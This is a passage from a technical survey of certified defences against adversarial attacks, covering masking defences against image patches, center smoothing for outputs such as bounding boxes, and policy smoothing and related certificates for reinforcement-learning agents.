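Later defences do the reverse, hiding a small area and showing the rest. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) moves a mask across the image so that at least one position covers the whole patch, wherever it is. The base model then receives at least one image without the patch, but the defender can't tell which, and the attacker may control the predictions on all the others.

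If all answers in the first round of masking agree, the defence returns that answer. Otherwise, it runs a second round, applying every mask again to each masked image whose answer differs from the majority. If the first mask hid the patch, all the doubly masked images are clean and should agree, so the defence returns their answer. If it did not, one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct answer. If the minority answer was wrong, the two disagree and the defence rejects it. If it rejects every minority answer, it returns the majority answer.

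The certificate requires the base model to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, a wrong answer cannot be unanimous in either round, and a correct answer that is in the minority in the first round always passes the second. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images with a clean accuracy of 83.9%, close to that of an undefended model.

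The procedure works with any classifier, but the guarantee is only useful if the classifier still works on masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested this on German traffic signs with a 2.4% patch. With ordinarily trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images. Training the same networks with masks raised this to 53.5% and 60.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Each image took 666 forward passes.

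*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends masking to certify classifiers that assign several labels to one image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) extends it to a weaker guarantee, in which the defence warns of a patch but need not recover the right label. An attacker can make a system with such a defence useless by repeatedly triggering warnings.

### The best results on ImageNet

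*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the highest certified accuracy reported in 2025 and 2026, at 77.6% for a 1% patch, 75.5% for 2% and 74.0% for 3%. It uses a single round of masks, placed so that several masks, six in the main experiments, cover each possible patch. If the classifier's answers on the masked images disagree and one class has exactly six votes, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

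The theorems of Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that the voting rule then picks the right class. For example, suppose the base model answers correctly on the six images in which a mask hides the patch and on one other, and the patch makes it assign all the rest to the same wrong class. The right class has seven votes instead of six, so the rule falls back on the majority and returns the wrong answer. Without a proof that excludes such cases, 75.5% is not a certified accuracy in the same sense as the other figures in the table, which are all for a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture.

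| Defence | Figures from | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing, convolutional network | Levine and Feizi | 44.6% | 13.9% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | Xiang and colleagues | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Column smoothing, vision transformer | Salman and colleagues | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| PatchCleanser | Xiang and colleagues | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| MSGreedyCutout | Lyu and colleagues | 82.4% | 64.9% |
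| CertMask, voting rule unproved | Lyu and colleagues | 84.5% | 75.5% |

### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

Masking now scores higher than smoothing on these figures, but they were all measured on clean test images. In use, an image may already contain a patch, and smoothing can certify that image as received, as it can for L2 attacks.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, proved that earlier masking defences cannot certify a patched image when the clean image has a certificate and the patch changes the base model's answer. One of the masks hides the patch and restores the original answer, so the model's answers on the masked versions do not all match its answer on the unmasked patched image. Certification always fails because it requires all of them to match.

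Their own defence, MRCert, tests combinations of up to four masks and can also certify patched images. They compared it with VOT-CrossCert, a recent smoothing defence, and *PatchCURE* (2023), a more efficient masking defence. In the table, round-trip accuracy is the share of images for which the clean version and every patched version receive a correct certificate. A 16 × 16 patch covers 0.5% of the image, and a 32 × 32 patch covers 2%.

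| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 0.5% patch | Round-trip, 0.5% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Round-trip, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT-CrossCert (smoothing) | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE (masking) | 81–82% | 63.5% | impossible | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert (masking) | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Round-trip accuracy is low because the condition is hard to meet. In column smoothing, a patch can reduce the lead by 2(*m* + *s* − 1) votes, and the patched image must still have a lead that large to be certified itself. The original image therefore needs twice that lead, which in the CIFAR-10 example is all 32 votes.

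## Center and policy smoothing: certifying complex outputs and total reward

The Wasserstein and patch certificates protect a class label, but a face detector returns a box and a game-playing agent produces a long series of actions. Center smoothing and policy smoothing reduce these outputs to a yes-or-no event so that the Gaussian bound applies. In center smoothing, the event is that the output lies within a given distance of a central output. In policy smoothing, it is that the agent's total reward passes a threshold.

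### The smallest ball that holds half the outputs

A slight change in a photograph may move a bounding box by one pixel, so it makes little sense to require an identical output. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead certifies a limit on how far an attack of a given L2 size can move the output, using a distance measure that the user chooses.

The base model runs on many noisy copies of the input, and the smoothed model returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. This center is used instead of the simpler average because one extreme output can shift an average a long way but doesn't affect the ball as long as it stays outside.

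The proof starts with a ball centered on the smoothed model's output for the clean image. Its radius *R* is large enough that the ball still holds more than half of the noisy outputs after any allowed attack. For the attacked image, the smoothed model outputs the center of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the noisy outputs. This second ball has radius at most *R*, because the first ball also holds at least half. The two balls must overlap, since otherwise they would together hold more than 100% of the attacked image's noisy outputs. Any point in the overlap is within *R* of both centers, so the attack moves the output by at most 2*R*.

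In practice the factor is 3, because finding the smallest ball is NP-complete for some distance measures. Kumar and Goldstein instead return the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. If the smallest ball has radius *r*, any two outputs inside it are at most 2*r* apart, so a ball of radius 2*r* around any one of them contains the others. The second distance in the proof can then be twice as long, which makes the total 3*R*.

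For LPIPS, a perceptual distance between images, the factor rises to 10. LPIPS adds up squared differences between features that a neural network extracts from the two images. With squared distances, the direct route between two points can be up to twice as long as a detour through a third. Allowing for this doubles the second leg from 2*R* to 4*R*, then doubles the total, *R* + 4*R*, to 10*R*.

### From attack size to percentile

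To find *R*, Kumar and Goldstein use the Gaussian bound in reverse. They ask what share of the clean image's noisy outputs the ball must hold so that enough remain after an attack of size ε. They aim for 55% instead of just over half, which leaves a margin of Δ = 0.05 for sampling errors. The required share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + ε/σ).

Φ⁻¹(0.55) is about 0.13. For an attack of size σ, the required share is Φ(1.13), or 87%, so *R* is the 87th percentile of the distances between the smoothed output and the noisy outputs. For an attack of size 2σ, *R* is the 98th percentile.

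A further correction for sampling raises the percentile. With 10,000 noisy copies it adds 1.6 percentage points, which turns 98.3% into 99.95%, so *R* depends on roughly the five largest of 10,000 distances. Just above 2σ, the percentile exceeds 100 and certification fails.

Kumar and Goldstein tested a ready-made face detector on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They measured the overlap of two boxes as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. For attacks of up to L2 size 0.5, with σ at half the attack size, the median guarantee over fifty test images was an overlap of at least 80%. The boxes also stayed close to those of the base model, which matters because a detector that always returned the same box would get a perfect certificate. On an image generator, with distance measured by LPIPS, the factor of 10 made the guaranteed distance grow quickly with the size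 of the attack.

A single ball works best when the outputs gather in one place. A model that predicts where a pedestrian will walk might put 45% of its outputs on the left, 45% on the right and the rest elsewhere, so no small ball would hold half of them. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides the output space into regions and averages the outputs in each after discarding outliers. Its certificate covers a set of boxes inside these regions instead of a single ball.

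*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies models that return a single number. It sets a limit on how much this number may change and looks for the largest attack that cannot push the change past that limit. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), which cites center smoothing as a forerunner, certifies the internal features that a multimodal language model extracts from its input, without retraining the model.

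### An attack budget for a whole episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns each observation into an action. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who tampers with the agent's observations but not with its environment. In the video game Pong, for example, the attacker can alter the picture the agent receives but not the path of the ball.

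The attacker has one budget, *B*, for an entire episode. If the change at step *t* has L2 size ε*ₜ*, the limit is

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + …) ≤ *B*.

With *B* = 1, the attacker can make a change of size 0.1 at each of 100 steps, or a single change of size 1. Earlier certificates for agents required every action to stay the same under attack, so they fail as soon as one action changes, even if the ball is nowhere near the paddle. Policy smoothing lets actions change and certifies only the total reward.

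The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the result. Smoothing adds almost no computation while the agent is in use, because the agent doesn't take a vote over many noisy copies. To compute the certificate, the defender runs thousands of complete episodes beforehand and counts how often the total reward passes the threshold.

### The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma

If the attacker had to choose every change before the episode began, the ordinary proof would be enough, because one could join all the observations into one long vector and the attack would shift the noise around it by at most *B*.

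A real attacker, however, can watch the agent. The agent's first action reveals something about the noise it has just drawn, and the attacker can use this to choose how to change the next observation. For example, the attacker might raise the second observation if the first noise value was positive and lower it if it was negative. Different parts of the noise distribution then move in different directions, so the attacked distribution is no longer the shifted copy of the clean one that the ordinary proof requires.

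Kumar and colleagues recover the bound by proving an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They first show that attackers gain nothing by acting at random, since some fixed set of choices does at least as much damage. They then work backwards from the end of the episode. Once everything before a given step has happened, the remaining budget is a known number. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the worst case depends only on the size of the remaining shift, not on which step or which pixel it affects. The proof can therefore move the remaining budget one step earlier without changing the worst case. Repeating this puts all of *B* into one coordinate of the first observation, and the attack becomes a fixed shift of size *B*. An event with probability *p* therefore keeps a probability of at least

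Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ).

If the agent passes the threshold in 95% of episodes and *B* equals σ, the lower bound is Φ(1.645 − 1), or 0.74, so the agent still passes in at least 74% of episodes under any attack within the budget.

A one-step game shows that no better bound can follow from *p*, *B* and σ alone. The agent earns the reward for action 1 and nothing for action 2. It takes action 1 whenever the first coordinate of its noisy observation is no more than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) above the true value, which happens with probability *p*. An attacker who raises that coordinate by *B* lowers the probability to exactly the bound. In most real games, using the whole budget on the first observation would be a poor attack, and the agent does better than the bound.

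Many games have more than two possible scores, so the defender applies the bound to every score threshold and adds up the results. Suppose an agent scores at least one point in 95% of episodes and two points in 80%, for an average of 1.75. With *B* = σ, the two probabilities remain at least 0.74 and 0.44, so the average is at least 1.18.

### Four games and a failure

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two simple control tasks and two Atari games. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. In Mountain Car, it must drive an underpowered car up a hill within 999 steps, and it chooses a continuous acceleration instead of picking an action from a list. The Atari games were Freeway, cut off after 250 steps, and a version of Pong that ends after the first goal, usually after about 100 steps. They computed the certificates from 10,000 episodes at 95%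 confidence.

They also wrote an attack that saves its budget for steps where a wrong action would greatly lower the agent's score. In one-goal Pong and Cartpole, undefended agents under this attack scored less than the smoothed agents were guaranteed to score under any attack of the same size. A stronger attack of that size could only widen this gap, because the guarantee would still hold.

The same kind of attack barely hurt the smoothed agents, which did much better than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because each action depends on a single random draw that the attacker cannot predict.

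The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 goals. The guarantee was lower than what undefended agents scored under attack. The bound must hold even for games in which one early change spoils all later rewards, but the rounds of Pong are almost independent.

A simplified example shows how much this weakens the guarantee. Suppose a match has 25 independent rounds, the agent wins each with probability 0.95, and the attacker's budget is 2.5σ. The attacker does the most damage by applying 0.5σ to every round, which uses the whole budget because √25 × 0.5 = 2.5. This can cut the chance of winning a round to 0.87. The certificate must apply the full 2.5σ to every round, so it guarantees only a 0.20 chance of winning each one. More noise would strengthen the guarantee, but the agent can't tolerate more noise just because the match is longer.

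### CROP: limits at every step

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), from the same year, uses a different threat model that limits the attack at each step separately. A limit of 0.1 per step over 100 steps allows the same total as *B* = 1, but the attacker cannot concentrate that total at a decisive moment.

CROP certifies single actions as well as reward. The agent estimates how much reward each action will bring, averages these estimates over noisy copies of the observation, and takes the action with the highest average. The gap between the two highest averages gives a radius within which no perturbation of the observation can change the action. In Pong, this radius rose and fell periodically during play, so the agent was more vulnerable at some moments than at others.

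For total reward, CROP offers two approaches. One adds noise throughout the episode, as policy smoothing does, and limits how fast the average reward can change with the attack. The proof treats the attack as one fixed vector, so it does not cover attackers who adapt. The bound is also loose because it relies on a general limit that holds for any reward function with the same range. The other approach starts from the certified actions. Wherever the attack could exceed the radius, it follows every action the attacker might cause and searches the resulting episodes for the lowest total reward. This gives an absolute minimum instead of an average, but the number of episodes to search can grow quickly with their length. The method also requires discrete actions, so it would not work for Mountain Car.

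### Does ReCePS give tighter bounds?

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) reports higher guarantees than policy smoothing against the same L2 attacks, most clearly in Freeway. But the proof using the one-step game shows that policy smoothing cannot be improved without more information about the game, and ReCePS uses the same information: the total rewards from noisy episodes, the noise level and the budget.

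The one-step proof covers a single threshold, but it extends to average reward. If the reward falls in steps as the first coordinate of the noisy observation rises, raising that coordinate by *B* brings every threshold down to its bound at once. Therefore, no valid method with the same information can improve on the guarantee of 1.18 in the two-point example.

In theory, ReCePS certifies less. It allows for every change an attack could make to the probabilities of whole episodes, up to a limit on a measure called the hockey-stick divergence. Under this limit, an attack can raise an event's probability from *u* to at most λ*u* + *D*, where λ is a parameter and *D* depends on λ, *B* and σ. This bound is a straight line in *u*, while the exact Gaussian bound is a curve that touches the line at only one point. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial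 State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes the relaxation as tight when it includes all values of the parameter, but Mu and colleagues tune a single value. With a single threshold, the best line gives the exact bound. In the two-point example, the same line must be used for both thresholds, and the best guarantee is 1.12 instead of 1.18.

Policy smoothing's guarantee is still at least as high as that of ReCePS after both are corrected for sampling error. Policy smoothing can make this correction with an inequality that covers all thresholds at once, while ReCePS uses one for a single average. With the same number of episodes and the same confidence level, both inequalities give the same margin, about 1.6% of the range for 10,000 episodes at 99% confidence.

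The reported gain must therefore come from how the two methods were implemented. Policy smoothing loses information if it splits the reward into only a few thresholds, as Mu and colleagues describe it, but the method allows more. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses every sampled reward as a threshold.

The range of rewards is another possible cause. The ReCePS formula depends on the lowest reward that can occur. Using the lowest reward in the sample instead would raise the result but invalidate the guarantee, because an attack can cause failures that never occurred in the sample. The error would be largest at low noise, when nearly all episodes go well. The advantage Mu and colleagues report does shrink as σ grows, though they suggest this is because more variable rewards make their estimates less accurate.

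ReCePS also certifies against attacks limited in L1 size, but policy smoothing already covers these because the L2 size of a change is never larger than its L1 size. The ReCePS certificate for attacks on actions is new. It covers an attacker who replaces a limited number of the agent's actions but leaves the observations alone. As a defence, the agent deliberately takes bad actions at random during training and use, so that it learns to recover from them.

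### Training agents for better certificates

Since the bound cannot improve without more information about the game, recent work tries to raise *p* by training better agents. Kumar and colleagues added noise during training. Wang and colleagues' method, CAMP, also rewards the agent for a large gap between the estimated values of its best two actions, so that noise or an attack is less likely to change its choice. Rewarding this gap alone made the agent overestimate the value of its actions, so a second network learns the values in the usual way and the agent imitates that network's choices. CAMP reached up to twice the certified reward of earlier training methods, but it only works for agents that choose from a list of actions.

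Li and colleagues train agents to avoid risk by maximizing, roughly, the average reward minus a penalty for the reward's variance. In Cartpole, a lunar landing game and a machine replacement problem, moderately cautious agents generally had higher certified rewards than agents trained only for average reward, especially against large attacks. This held even when the certificate covered only average reward. Making the agents too cautious lowered their certified rewards again.

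These certificates all assume that the attacker acts after training. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead bounds the expected total reward of an agent trained on recorded data that an attacker has partly altered.
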